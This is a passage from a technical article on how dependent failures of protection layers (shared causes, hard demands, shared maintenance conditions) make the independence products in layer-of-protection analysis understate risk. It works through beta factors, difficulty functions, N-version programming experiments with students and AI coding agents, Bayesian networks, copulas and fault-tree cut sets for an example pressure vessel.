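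Shared causes usually matter far more than test timing. For two layers with PFDs of 0.01, same-day testing has the same effect as a β of about 0.3%, well below the IEC checklist's minimum of 1% for sensors and valves. For three such layers, same-day testing doubles the joint failure probability, whereas a β of 10% multiplies it by about 1,000 in the basic model. Timing matters more when layers are less reliable. For two layers with PFDs of 0.1, same-day testing is equivalent to a β of about 4%.

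The choice of test days also affects how long a shared-cause failure goes undetected. If a shared cause disables both trips and the crew tests them once a year on the same day, both trips stay out of service together for six months on average. If the test days are half a year apart, the crew discovers the problem after three months on average and can restore at least one trip. The 61508 Association recommends that when a crew finds a fault in a staggered test, it also check the other devices for the same fault. The association estimates that this divides the common-cause contribution by the number of devices.

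For the vessel's two trips, each with a PFD of 0.01, the joint failure probabilities are:

| Test schedule | β = 0 | β = 2% | β = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing ignored | 0.00010 | 0.00030 | 0.00108 |
| Same day | 0.00013 | 0.00033 | 0.00111 |
| Half a year apart | 0.00008 | 0.00018 | 0.00057 |

At a β of 10%, correcting the calculation for same-day tests changes the result by less than 3%, but moving one of the test days roughly halves the actual risk. The vessel would burst about 0.000011 times a year with same-day tests, slightly above the target of 0.00001, and about 0.000006 times a year with staggered tests.

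The improvement from staggering tests depends on the crew restoring a trip properly when it finds a fault. If the shared cause is a plugging fluid or a wrong calibration procedure, the repaired trip may soon fail again. Staggering can also be inconvenient, because a plant that must stop production for tests would need a second shutdown each year. The 61508 Association says it would be very unusual for a plant to test the sensors of a single trip in rotation.

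## Demands that are hard for every layer

Two layers can fail together even when both are in working order. In a runaway reaction, the heat of the reaction speeds it up and produces still more heat. The pressure in the vessel may rise so fast that the vessel bursts before the trip has shut off the feed, and the reaction may make more gas than the relief valve can vent. The same demand is then too much for both devices, even though they share no component or cause of breakdown and could both have passed a proof test that morning.

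Fault trees and beta factors usually cover equipment faults, so an analyst can easily leave out demands that are hard for every layer. The mathematics for including them comes from software reliability. Programs do not wear out, so a program fails only when it receives an input that it handles wrongly.

### The difficulty function

Let x be one particular demand, with its own temperature, speed of pressure rise and so on. The difficulty function θ(x) is the probability that a layer fails on demand x. It might be 0.002 for a slow pressure rise and close to 1 for a violent runaway. A layer's PFD is E[θ], the average of θ(x) over all demands, weighted by how often each one occurs.

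For hardware, much of the uncertainty is about whether the device will be working when the demand arrives. A program, however, normally gives the same result every time it receives the same input. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, therefore took the probability of failure over all the programs that people might have written for the same task.

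Suppose two layers have the same difficulty function and, on any given demand, fail independently. Both then fail on demand x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all demands gives

joint failure probability = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ),

where the second step is just the definition of the variance. The product of the two PFDs is E[θ]², so it is too low by exactly the variance of the difficulty. A variance is never negative, and it is zero only if all demands are equally hard. Dividing by the product gives

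understatement factor = 1 + Var(θ)/E[θ]².

For example, suppose 10% of demands on the vessel are hard, and the trip and the relief valve each fail on these with probability 0.08. On the other 90%, each fails with probability 0.0022. The PFD of each layer is 0.1 × 0.08 + 0.9 × 0.0022, or about 0.01, as before. The joint failure probability is

0.1 × 0.08² + 0.9 × 0.0022² = 0.00064,

which is about six times the product. The hard demands account for over 99% of it.

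The chain rule gives the same answer. If the trip has failed, there is an 80% chance that the demand was hard, so the relief valve's failure probability rises from 0.01 to about 0.065.

With these figures the vessel bursts 0.0000064 times a year, which still meets its target of 0.00001. But this assumes the operator is equally likely to fail on every demand, and a fast pressure rise leaves less time to respond to the alarm. If the operator fails on 55% of the hard demands and 5% of the others, the operator's PFD is still 0.1, but the vessel bursts 0.000035 times a year. That is 3.5 times the target, even though all three PFDs in the worksheet are correct.

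### Layers that find different demands hard

A trip and a relief valve work in different ways, so they are unlikely to have the same difficulty function. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs that teams develop by different methods. Each method has its own difficulty function, θA or θB, and the average of θA(x) × θB(x) is

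joint failure probability = E[θA] × E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB).

The covariance is positive if the same demands tend to be hard for both layers. It is negative if demands that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other, and then the product overstates the risk. For example, fast pressure rises might be hard for the trip, while a sticky fluid that plugs the inlet might be hard for the relief valve. The last row of the table uses the same probabilities as before, 0.08 and 0.0022, but makes a different 10% of demands hard for each layer.

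| Demands, with both PFDs about 0.01 | Joint failure probability | Understatement factor |
|---|---|---|
| All equally hard | 0.0001 | 1 |
| 10% hard for both layers | 0.00064 | 6 |
| 0.1% that neither layer can stop | 0.00108 | 11 |
| 10% hard for the trip, another 10% for the relief valve | 0.00004 | 0.4 |

Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, see no way to justify assuming a negative covariance between difficulty functions in a real application. They think the covariance is likely to be positive, though smaller than if the functions were identical.

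If θ is constant for one of the layers, the covariance is zero, however much θ varies for the other. This can affect which second layer a company should choose. Suppose the trip has the hard and easy demands of the first example. A second layer with a PFD of 0.01 and the same weaknesses gives a joint failure probability of 0.00064. A layer that fails on 2% of demands of every kind gives 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002, so the pair fails about a third as often even though this layer fails twice as often by itself.

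Analysts rarely know both difficulty functions. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2004), in *The impact of 'difficulty' variation on the probability of coincident failure*, faced this problem with a reactor protection system that had two channels, one of them partly software. They could estimate the hardware's failure probability for each of fewer than 20 types of demand, but had only an average for the software. To find the worst case, they took the types of demand in order, starting with the one on which the other channel was weakest, and assigned as many of the software's failures as possible to each.

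If the company knows how the vessel's relief valve performs on hard and easy demands but has only an average for the trip, the worst case is that the trip fails only on hard demands. The joint failure probability is then 0.01 × 0.08 = 0.0008. This is far below the Fréchet limit of 0.01 and low enough for the vessel to meet its target if the operator is independent. The bound fails if difficulty also varies within a type of demand.

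### Twenty-seven programs and a million inputs

Researchers could test independence directly in software by running many programs on the same inputs. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs for the same task, and a computer runs them all and takes the majority answer. The method's reliability analysis assumed that the programs fail independently.

For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson asked 27 students at two American universities to each write a program from the same specification, without discussing it with each other. The program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile, using 15 conditions, many of them geometric. Each program first had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers drew different tests for each program so that a common set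 would not filter out shared mistakes. They then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a well-tested reference program.

Six programs never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.0007. According to a recalculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), two or more programs would have failed together on about 127 inputs if the failures had been independent. They actually did so on 1,255 inputs, including two on which eight programs failed.

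The published failure counts also show that pairs differed too much for an average to describe any one of them well. One program from the University of Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and one from the University of California, Irvine, failed on all 323. The Irvine program failed 936 times in total, so the understatement factor for the pair was about 1,070, the highest that those failure rates allow. Another pair failed together 15 times, when independence predicts 11.

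Some shared mistakes are easy to understand. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot one of the two cases. Inputs that triggered mistakes like this were the hard demands. This mistake caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program failed every time the second did.

### The dispute over the experiment

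Algirdas Avizienis, a computer scientist at UCLA who had led the development of N-version programming, rejected the experiment as a test of the method. Avizienis (1990), in *Software Fault Tolerance*, describes a process that isolates the teams under strict rules, controls how their questions are answered, and deliberately varies their languages, tools or algorithms. He and several former students argued that the Virginia and Irvine students had worked too casually, on too small a problem and with too little testing. They cited a UCLA study of six programs in which testers removed 82 faults before acceptance and found only one identical pair among them.

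Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that different faults can make two programs fail on the same input, so identical faults are the wrong thing to count. They found no evidence that the UCLA study had tested independence. Its 64-page specification also prescribed algorithms, which left the teams less room to differ. Their strongest evidence was a NASA study of 20 programs from four universities. That study used a development method close to UCLA's and also rejected independence, and one of the critics had taken part in it.

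The data support Knight and Leveson's conclusion that the failures were not independent. Knight and Leveson said that only controlled experiments could settle whether a stricter process would reduce the dependence. Their experiment used only short programs, written mostly by people with little professional experience.

The two sides were partly arguing about different claims. Avizienis's "fundamental conjecture" was that separate development would greatly reduce the probability of identical faults, which is a weaker claim than independence. Redundancy did help a great deal. Majority votes among three of the 27 programs failed at an average rate of 0.00004, about 17 times less often than single programs. But multiplying the programs' failure rates as if they were independent would have given about 0.000001, which is too low by a factor of nearly 40.

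### The same task with AI coding agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems that write and test code by themselves. They combined five coding tools, 23 language models and three programming languages into 69 set-ups, and each set-up wrote one program from the 1986 specification. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed 200 tests, and the researchers then ran those 48 on a million random inputs.

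More than half of the 48 programs never failed. Two or more failed together on 429 inputs, 3.7 times the 115 expected if failures were independent. That ratio is well below the tenfold excess of 1986, but one poor program distorts it. That program failed 10,469 times, and its chance overlaps with the others account for about 85 of the 115 expected. Within a single language, the ratio ranged from 17 for Python to 155 for Pascal. Shape of Code recalculated these ratios as about 7 for Python and 70 for the other two languages.

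Changing the language or the coding tool often made no difference to which inputs a program failed on. The paper's pairwise figures imply that 16 of the 48 programs, spread over all three languages, failed on exactly the same inputs, apparently 419 of them. On those inputs θ is at least a third, while an average program fails on 0.04% of all inputs. Two programs picked at random from the 48 would both fail on at least 45 inputs in a million. Multiplying their average failure rates gives 0.15 in a million, which is too low by a factor of about 300.

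Most of the shared failures came from two conditions that test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points. If the points form a long, flat triangle, a much smaller circle can contain them, so these programs gave the wrong answer for some flat triangles. Ron and colleagues trace many of the shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. The circle conditions seem to have been hard rather than ambiguous, because the specification was clear enough to show that the programs' method was wrong.

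The models' training data probably overlap, so a shared habit may have contributed to the mistake as much as the geometry did. The difficulty function does not separate these explanations, because a demand counts as hard whenever the designers in question tend to get it wrong, for whatever reason.

Majority voting among three programs lowered the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million. Three programs from the group of 16 would have gained nothing from voting. The experiment covered only one task, and each set-up produced only one program, so a repeat could give different counts.

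None of these factors applies to a trip and a relief valve, which work on different principles. But Littlewood and colleagues warn that this difference does not establish independence, since the designers of both systems may have found the same demands difficult.

### What separate and paired tests reveal

Suppose an engineer tests the trip on 10,000 realistic demands and the relief valve on another 10,000, and each fails 100 times. The results give E[θA] and E[θB], both 0.01, but not the covariance. They fit every row of the table above equally well, though the joint failure probability ranges from 0.00004 to 0.00108. More tests of the same kind would only make the two averages more precise.

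Ordinary proof tests reveal even less, because they mostly check whether a device works. A relief valve that opens at the right pressure passes, even if it is too small for a runaway reaction. A PFD estimated from these tests leaves out the hardest demands, so it can be too low for each layer as well as for the pair.

Separate tests are more useful if the engineer sorts the demands by type. In the first example, each layer would fail on 8% of hard demands when tested separately. Multiplying the failure probabilities within each type and then averaging over the types gives the correct 0.00064. Littlewood and colleagues show that this method accounts for covariance between types but not within them. Suppose each layer fails with probability 0.32 on the same quarter of the hard demands and never fails on the rest. Each layer's overall failure rate on hard demands would still be 8%, but the joint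 failure probability would be 0.0026, four times the engineer's estimate.

Paired tests put both layers through the same demands and count how often both fail, so nobody has to sort the demands correctly beforehand. A version with fewer valve tests starts with demands on which the trip has already failed and tests the relief valve only on those. Among 100 such demands, the valve would fail about six times in the first example, compared with once if the layers were independent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes a similar measure for AI systems that write software and AI systems that check it. The measure is the checker's miss rate on the writer's own flaws divided by its miss rate on flaws from elsewhere, which is the same ratio as the understatement factor.

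Test demands must occur in the same proportions as real ones. Nobody can set off thousands of runaways in a real vessel, so the engineer would have to simulate most of them. If the simulation leaves out the most violent reactions, paired tests will miss them too.

Showing that a pair of layers is reliable also takes many tests. By Littlewood and colleagues' calculation, 99% confidence in a joint failure probability of 0.0001, the product for the trip and the relief valve, requires about 46,000 demands without a joint failure. A probability of 0.000001 would require 4.6 million. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the reliability required of software whose failure could kill people.

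An assessor who already has good reasons to expect little dependence can manage with fewer test demands. *Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 software-based system* (Littlewood and Povyakalo, 2012) considers two channels with failure probabilities of 0.0001 and 0.001, and a claimed failure probability of 0.000001 for the pair. If the assessor sees a 10% chance that the channels fail together more often than the product predicts, the claim needs 43,667 demands without a joint failure. If the assessor puts that chance at 1%, it needs 1,055. Many projects could run that many, but the smaller number depends heavily on a judgement that the tests barely check.

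When a paired test produces joint failures, the engineer also learns which demands caused them. Ron and colleagues found the circle mistake by examining such cases. In a plant, the engineer might find that nearly all joint failures come from fast runaways. The company could then fit a larger relief valve or add a layer that stops the reaction itself.

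## Bayesian networks for conditions that several layers share

Some conditions that affect several layers are features of the demand, such as a violent runaway reaction, while others are features of the plant, such as poor maintenance. Poor maintenance does not necessarily disable the trip or the relief valve, but it makes both more likely to have failed. Such a condition does not fit well into an ordinary fault tree, where a basic event either disables a component or does not occur. A Bayesian network can include conditions that only raise the probability of failure.

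### Nodes, arrows and tables

A Bayesian network is a diagram that shows uncertain quantities as nodes and the direct links between them as arrows. An arrow from one node to another means that the state of the first, called the parent, affects the probabilities of the second. The arrows may not form a loop. Each node has a conditional probability table, which lists the probability of each of its states for every combination of its parents' states.

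To find the probability of any complete set of states, the analyst multiplies one entry from each table:

P(X₁, X₂, …, Xₙ) = P(X₁ | parents of X₁) × … × P(Xₙ | parents of Xₙ).

A Bayesian network factors the joint probability by the chain rule, except that each factor depends only on the node's parents instead of all earlier nodes. Leaving out an arrow therefore assumes that, in the plant, the later node doesn't depend on the earlier one once the later node's parents are known.

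Take a network with three nodes, in which arrows run from maintenance to the trip and from maintenance to the relief valve.

| Maintenance | Probability | Trip fails | Relief valve fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Adequate | 0.95 | 0.0047 | 0.0047 |

Each layer's PFD is 0.05 × 0.11 + 0.95 × 0.0047, or about 0.01, the same as in the worksheet. No arrow joins the trip and the relief valve, so for a given state of maintenance they fail independently. The joint failure probability is

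0.05 × 0.11² + 0.95 × 0.0047² = 0.00063,

about six times the product. Poor maintenance accounts for 97% of it, although it holds only 5% of the time. The vessel bursts 0.0000063 times a year and still meets its target.

The arithmetic is the same as for hard demands, and an event tree that branched on maintenance first would give the same answer. A network becomes more useful when there are several shared conditions, or when plant staff learn something about one of the layers.

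### What a failed proof test reveals

Suppose a proof test finds that the trip has failed. Bayes' theorem gives the new probability that maintenance is poor:

P(poor | trip failed) = 0.05 × 0.11 / 0.01 = 0.55.

The relief valve's PFD is now 0.55 × 0.11 + 0.45 × 0.0047, or about 0.063. This is six times its value before the test, although nobody has examined the valve.

Repairing the trip does not bring this figure back down. If maintenance stays as it was, both layers have a PFD of 0.063 after the repair, and their joint failure probability is about 0.0067. The expected frequency of vessel bursts would then be 0.000067 per year, nearly seven times the tolerable frequency, while the LOPA worksheet would still show 0.000001. The company should therefore test the relief valve early and find out how good its maintenance is.

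A passed test changes the probability of poor maintenance much less, lowering it from 5% to 4.5%. Ten passes in a row lower it to 1.7% if maintenance has not changed in the meantime.

If an inspector establishes that maintenance is poor, the relief valve's PFD is 0.11 whether or not the trip has failed, because the trip's failure mattered only as evidence about maintenance.

### Turning a fault tree into a network

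An analyst who already has a fault tree can convert it to a Bayesian network by following the steps in *Bayesian Networks for Dependability Analysis* (Portinale and Bobbio, 2013). Each basic event becomes a node without parents, and its failure probability goes into that node's table. A component that appears in several places in the tree still gets only one node. Each gate becomes a node whose parents are the gate's inputs. Its table contains a 1 where all the inputs have failed, for an AND gate, or where at least one has, for an OR gate, and a 0 everywhere else.

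A Bayesian network converted from a fault tree still omits whatever the tree left out. For the two trips that share a transmitter, the network has a single transmitter node with arrows to both trips, and it gives a joint failure probability of 0.00206, the same as the fault tree.

Portinale and Bobbio's example is an industrial controller with three processing channels, a voting device and two power supplies. The probability that it has failed after 400,000 hours, about 46 years, is 0.22. The network can also infer the likely causes of a failure. Without knowing whether the controller has failed, an input unit is slightly more likely to be faulty than an output unit, at 0.106 against 0.093. Given that the controller has failed, an input unit is less likely to be faulty than an output unit, at 0.17 against 0.20, because the controller has more redundancy on the input side and can better tolerate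 a faulty input unit.

The tables can also contain values between 0 and 1. In a "noisy-OR" gate, each cause produces the failure only with a certain probability, and the causes act separately. The gate can include a "leak", a small probability of failure when none of the listed causes is present. The maintenance example fits this form. The leak is 0.0047, and poor maintenance causes a failure with probability 0.106, since

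1 − (1 − 0.0047) × (1 − 0.106) = 0.11.

If the shared condition always disables both layers, the network reduces to the formula for a common-cause failure. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026) treats a shared sensor, power supply or maintenance procedure this way.

Nodes can also have more than two states. In Portinale and Bobbio's example, a power supply can be working, dead or producing too high a voltage, and an over-voltage from one supply damages a processor with probability 0.67. If both supplies produce an over-voltage, the probability of damage is 1 − 0.33 × 0.33, or 0.89. In the same probability table, one dead supply is certain to disable the processors. This looks like a mistake, because the controller has a second supply so that it can survive the loss of one. A reader couldn't find it from the diagram, because the arrows are the same whatever the table contains.

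### A propane feed line and a burning tank

Several process-safety studies have applied these networks to particular plants. *Safety analysis in process facilities* (Khakzad, Khan and Amyotte, 2011) analysed a line that feeds propane to a column. An automatic valve controls the pressure, and an operator can close a manual valve if the automatic one fails. A fault tree and a Bayesian network both gave a failure probability of 0.272.

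They then added an alarm with three states: silent, sounding correctly and sounding falsely. The operator never closes the valve if the alarm is silent, and fails 1% of the time if it sounds correctly. They chose the alarm's probabilities so that the operator's overall failure probability stayed at 0.27, but the probability that the whole system fails still dropped to about 0.115.

The apparent large benefit from modelling dependence comes mainly from a change in what the operator's 0.27 measures. Most of that 0.27 reflects occasions when the automatic valve was working, the alarm was rightly silent and the operator had nothing to do. The paper's figures imply that the operator fails only about 2% of the time when the automatic valve has failed. Using 0.02 as the operator's PFD in the original fault tree would have given nearly the same result as the network.

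A later paper, *Dynamic safety analysis of process systems by mapping bow-tie into Bayesian network* (Khakzad, Khan and Amyotte, 2013), converts a whole bow tie into a Bayesian network. It draws an arrow from one protection layer to a later one only if the later layer's failure probability depends on whether the earlier one has failed. The case is a 2006 accident in Bellwood, Illinois, in which a heated tank of flammable solvents boiled over and the vapour ignited, killing one person. In the model, the alarm fails with probability 0.0013 if there is a fire but 0.225 if there is only vapour.

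Again the network reproduced the results of the original diagram, and its advantage was that it could be updated as incidents occurred. Khakzad and colleagues updated it with four years of invented incident records, none of which included the worst outcome, a fire in which both the sprinkler and the alarm fail. The estimated probability of that outcome still rose by about four orders of magnitude, because the records of smaller incidents contained more vapour releases and layer failures than the original figures implied.

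The same case shows how a network can leave out a demand that exceeds a layer's capacity. Investigators found that the tank's ventilation could not have handled so much vapour even in working order. The model gives the ventilation a failure probability of only about 0.07, mostly from the chance of a broken fan belt. Treating ventilation failure as certain once the tank boils raises the probability of a vapour release from 0.0017 to about 0.023.

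### A LOPA worksheet redrawn as a network

In *Analysis of Independent Protection Layers and Safety Instrumented System*, Unnikrishnan, Shrihari and Siddiqui started from an actual LOPA worksheet for a vessel that separates oil from gas. Dangerous pressure surges occur 0.01 times a year, and the control valves fail to handle one in ten. With a small contribution from a faulty relief valve, the vessel would burst 0.0012 times a year if it had no emergency shutdown valve. The tolerable frequency is 0.000001 times a year, so the worksheet requires a shutdown valve with a PFD of about 0.0008.

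They then added a node for whether the plant tests the relief valve on schedule. If the plant does not, the valve's PFD rises from 0.0002 to 0.0007 and the burst frequency rises to 0.0017 per year. This node is easier to fill in than one for "poor maintenance", because anyone can check the test dates.

They also added a shared cause, a fire that is present with probability 0.02 and, if present, disables both the control valves and the shutdown valve with probability 0.8 by damaging their air pipes and cables. The burst frequency rose only from 0.0012 to 0.0013 per year, which they call a very minor change. But the calculation gives no credit for the shutdown valve, because it is meant to find out how good that valve has to be, so the result leaves out the effect of losing both layers at once.

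On the same figures, the fire disables both layers on 0.02 × 0.8 = 0.016 of demands. If the shutdown valve has a PFD of 0.0008 from all other causes, multiplying the two layers' PFDs gives 0.00008, but the joint failure probability is about 200 times higher. The surges would burst the vessel 0.00016 times a year, 160 times the tolerable frequency. No shutdown valve exposed to this fire could achieve the required PFD, however reliable it was otherwise.

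### Copulas

To use a Bayesian network, an analyst must represent each shared condition as a node. An analyst who has only measurements that rise and fall together can instead use a copula, a function that combines the separate probability distributions of two or more quantities into a joint distribution with a chosen strength of dependence.

Guo (2019), in *Copula-based models for risk analysis of process systems with dependencies*, added copulas to a bow tie so that both the causes of an accident and the failures of the safety barriers could depend on each other. For a release of hexane from a distillation column, this gave a significantly higher accident probability than the ordinary bow tie. Guo also built a Bayesian network with copulas, and its most probable explanation of a real accident matched the investigators' report. Hashemi, Khan and Ahmed propose a similar network in *Multivariate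 probabilistic safety analysis of process facilities*. Ghosh, Ahmed and colleagues (2020) compared such a network with an ordinary one for process variables that are strongly and nonlinearly related.

The choice of copula can matter more than the measured dependence. Suppose the condition of the trip and of the relief valve each vary along a scale, and each device fails when it is in its worst 1%. Kendall's tau, a measure of how consistently two quantities rise and fall together, is 0.2. Two standard copulas with that value of tau are

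Farlie–Gumbel–Morgenstern: p₁p₂ × [1 + 0.9(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)] = 0.00019

Clayton: (p₁^(−0.5) + p₂^(−0.5) − 1)^(−2) = 0.0028.

The Clayton copula makes joint failure 15 times more likely because it ties the worst conditions of the two devices together more closely. It gives a burst frequency of 0.000028 per year, which is too high to pass, while the other copula gives 0.0000019 per year, which passes. Measurements from ordinary days are of little use for choosing the right copula for the worst 1%.

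*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) combines copulas and a Bayesian network for self-driving cars on highways. Rain is one shared condition, because it shortens the distance at which sensors detect an obstacle and lengthens the car's stopping distance. In one worked example, another vehicle partly blocks the lane. Radar, camera and lidar are each used to detect it separately, and the car brakes if two of the three request braking. A copula fitted to data from customers' cars describes how the other vehicle's position and angle vary with the car's speed, and the network uses these variables as parents of the sensors' detection distances.

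The evidence about dependence is weakest for complete misses, which matter most. In the example, the three sensors miss zero, one and two times in 1,000 runs on a test track. The framework estimates each failure probability as (failures + 1)/(runs + 2), which gives about 0.001, 0.002 and 0.003, but the printed values are mistakenly ten times lower. If the sensors miss independently, the probability that at least two miss is 0.000011, above the allowed 0.0000005. The printed values would give 0.00000011, so the sensors would wrongly appear to meet the limit.

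The framework permits this independence assumption when technical measures support it, such as different kinds of sensor and separate training data. Where engineers can identify a common cause, the framework recommends splitting the data by that cause. It mentions the beta-factor model as an alternative but notes that the dependence is hard to estimate because failures are so rare.

### Bayesian LOPA

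The term "Bayesian LOPA" usually refers to using Bayes' theorem to improve the values that go into an ordinary LOPA, rather than using a Bayesian network to model shared conditions. *Bayesian-lopa methodology for risk assessment of an LNG importation terminal* takes this approach. Few failure records exist for liquefied natural gas (LNG) terminals, so the method starts with generic data and updates them with records from LNG plants. The thesis applies the method to seven accident scenarios and ranks them by risk.

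A beta distribution represents the generic data for a PFD and acts like a record of earlier tests. Suppose it is equivalent to 100 tests with one failure, which gives a starting PFD of 0.01. If the plant then tests the trip 100 times and finds three failures, the updated PFD is (1 + 3)/(100 + 100) = 0.02.

The calculation then multiplies the updated PFDs as before. After one failed test of the trip, this method would raise the trip's PFD from 0.01 to about 0.02 and leave the relief valve's at 0.01. In the maintenance network, the same failed test raises both PFDs to 0.063. Better estimates of each PFD are useful, but they do not correct the assumption that the layers fail independently.

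Uncertainty about a PFD can introduce a dependence that the product ignores. If the vessel has two automatic trips of the same model, the analyst is uncertain about one PFD that applies to both. If the model is worse than expected, both trips are worse. With the beta distribution above, the average of the squared PFD is 0.0002, twice the square of the average. The analyst's uncertainty about the model therefore acts as a shared condition, even if the trips have no shared cause of failure.

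### Where the conditional probabilities come from

The LOPA product for two layers needs two numbers, while the maintenance network needs five. The count grows quickly because a node with n two-state parents has 2ⁿ rows in its table. If ten conditions each affected both layers, the analyst would need 2,058 numbers. Noisy-OR gates reduce this to 32, but only by assuming that the conditions act separately. Poor maintenance and a sticky fluid might well raise the probability of failure more in combination than that assumption implies.

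Most of these numbers come from judgement. *The Digital Divide in Process Safety* (2023), which uses both LOPA and Bayesian networks, states that conditional probability tables usually rest on expert knowledge. Unnikrishnan and colleagues also tried a noisy-AND gate, which lets an accident occur even if some layers work, and acknowledge that they assumed its values. With those values, the layers fail to stop 6.4% of surges even when every layer works. Few engineers would accept that figure if asked directly, but it follows from three entries of 0.6 that look reasonable.

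Plant records could supply some of the network's probabilities, with less relative uncertainty than a joint failure probability estimated by counting joint failures. Suppose a company has tested both the trip and the relief valve on 2,000 occasions and knows the state of maintenance each time. It would expect only about one joint failure, which would give a 95% confidence interval of about 0.00001 to 0.003 for the joint failure probability. But about 100 of the occasions would fall in periods of poor maintenance, and each layer would fail about 11 times in those. Eleven failures in 100 tests give a 95% confidence interval of about 0.06 to 0.19 for a layer's PFD under poor maintenance.

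The table shows how much this range matters. Both layers have an overall PFD of 0.01 in every row, so the worksheet would be the same for all rows.

| Share of time maintenance is poor | PFD when poor | PFD otherwise | Both fail | Vessel bursts, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.06 | 0.0074 | 0.00023 | 0.0000023 |
| 5% | 0.11 | 0.0047 | 0.00063 | 0.0000063 |
| 5% | 0.19 | 0.0005 | 0.0018 | 0.000018 |
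| 1% | 0.11 | 0.0090 | 0.00020 | 0.0000020 |
| 1% | 0.50 | 0.0051 | 0.0025 | 0.000025 |

The network narrows the range of the joint failure probability from several hundredfold to about eightfold, but the vessel's target of 0.00001 per year still lies inside that range. The result is sensitive because the excess over the product grows with the square of the gap between the two PFDs. If maintenance is poor 5% of the time, the vessel misses its target once the PFD under poor maintenance exceeds about 0.14, a threshold that could be checked against the maintenance records.

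Some methods carry such ranges through the whole calculation. *The Digital Divide in Process Safety* describes credal networks, which replace each single probability with a range. *Process accident model considering dependency among contributory factors* (2016) calculates lower and upper bounds for each barrier's failure probability and for the accident's probability. As with the Fréchet bounds, a scenario passes if its upper bound is below the target. Pasman and Rogers, in *Can we verify and intrinsically validate risk assessment results?*, think a partly quantitative method is enough for many decisions about tolerable risk, which leaves the fuller calculation for complex or problematic cases.

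Giving the probabilities in the tables as ranges does not account for an arrow missing from the network. Suppose the same technician neglects both devices when maintenance is poor, so that their failures have a correlation of 0.2 during those periods. The joint failure probability rises from 0.00063 to 0.0016, and the vessel misses its target, even though every entry in the original tables is still correct.

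## One overpressure case calculated by four methods

The layers in a real plant can depend on each other in more than one way at once. Suppose the vessel's alarm and trip read the same pressure transmitter, and solids from the process fluid can both stop the trip's shut-off valve from closing and plug the relief valve's inlet. The control loop has its own transmitter, and we assume for now that solids don't affect its valve.

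| Layer | PFD | Shared transmitter | Shared fouling | Remaining parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm and operator | 0.1 | 0.002 | none | 0.098 |
| Trip | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.007 |
| Relief valve | 0.01 | none | 0.001 | 0.009 |

The vessel now has all three relationships that Jin and Summers consider in their gas-pipeline study. The alarm and the trip are dependent because they share a component, the trip and the relief valve are "pseudo-independent" because of the fouling, and the alarm and the relief valve are independent.

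Jin and Summers, of SIS-TECH Solutions, think that giving a partly dependent layer full credit may be too optimistic and that giving it no credit is pessimistic. They model the pipeline's incident scenarios with reduced event trees and its protection layers with fault trees, and solve the two together.

The two LOPA treatments of the vessel differ by a factor of 100. Full credit for every layer gives a joint failure probability of 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00001. An analyst who follows the independence rule can credit the alarm and the relief valve, which share nothing with each other, but has to exclude the trip. That gives 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001.

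### Four cut sets

Write T for a failed transmitter, F for fouling, and A, B and C for failures in the remaining parts of the alarm, trip and relief valve. All three layers fail if

(T or A) and (T or F or B) and (F or C).

Multiplying this out gives 12 combinations, and removing the redundant ones leaves four minimal cut sets.

| Minimal cut set | Probability | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Transmitter and fouling | 0.000002 | 2% |
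| Transmitter and relief valve's remaining parts | 0.000018 | 14% |
| Alarm's remaining parts and fouling | 0.000098 | 79% |
| Remaining parts of all three layers | 0.000006 | 5% |
| Total | 0.000124 | 100% |

The LOPA worksheet understates the vessel's burst frequency by a factor of about 12. The vessel bursts 0.0000124 times a year, which exceeds the target of 0.00001 by about a quarter, although the worksheet gives a tenfold margin below the target.

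Adding the cut sets' probabilities counts their overlaps more than once. Tolo and Andrews avoid this with a binary decision diagram, which splits on one component at a time into "failed" and "working". No two paths through the diagram can occur together, so their probabilities can be added without double counting. Here the exact total is 0.0001239, and the overlaps hardly matter. Testing all the hardware on the same day would raise the total by only about 7%.

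### One β for all three layers

An analyst who has not traced these connections might apply a single β to the whole set. With a β of 10% and the smallest PFD, the joint failure probability is

0.1 × 0.01 + 0.099 × 0.009 × 0.009 ≈ 0.00101,

about eight times the fault tree's total. Applying the same β to the geometric mean of the three PFDs gives about 0.0022.

Better records could make the estimate worse. The transmitter causes 20% of the trip's failures and fouling causes 10%, so an engineer who studied them might reasonably report that 30% have a shared cause. A β of 30% gives 0.003, which is 24 times too high because neither cause disables all three layers. A transmitter failure leaves the relief valve working, and fouling leaves the alarm working.

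A β of about 1.1% would give the correct total but attribute too many of the joint failures, 92%, to a cause that disables every layer. The β model would therefore understate the benefit of improving the alarm. Halving the failures in the alarm's remaining parts, including the operator's mistakes, would reduce joint failures by 4% according to the β model and by 42% according to the fault tree.

The single β would suit this vessel if the solids also plugged the small pipe to the transmitter. Fouling would then disable all three layers and become a cut set by itself, and the fault tree would give about 0.00102, almost the same as the result with a β of 10%. The analyst therefore has to find out which equipment the fouling reaches before choosing between the two models.

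### The network, before and after a failed test

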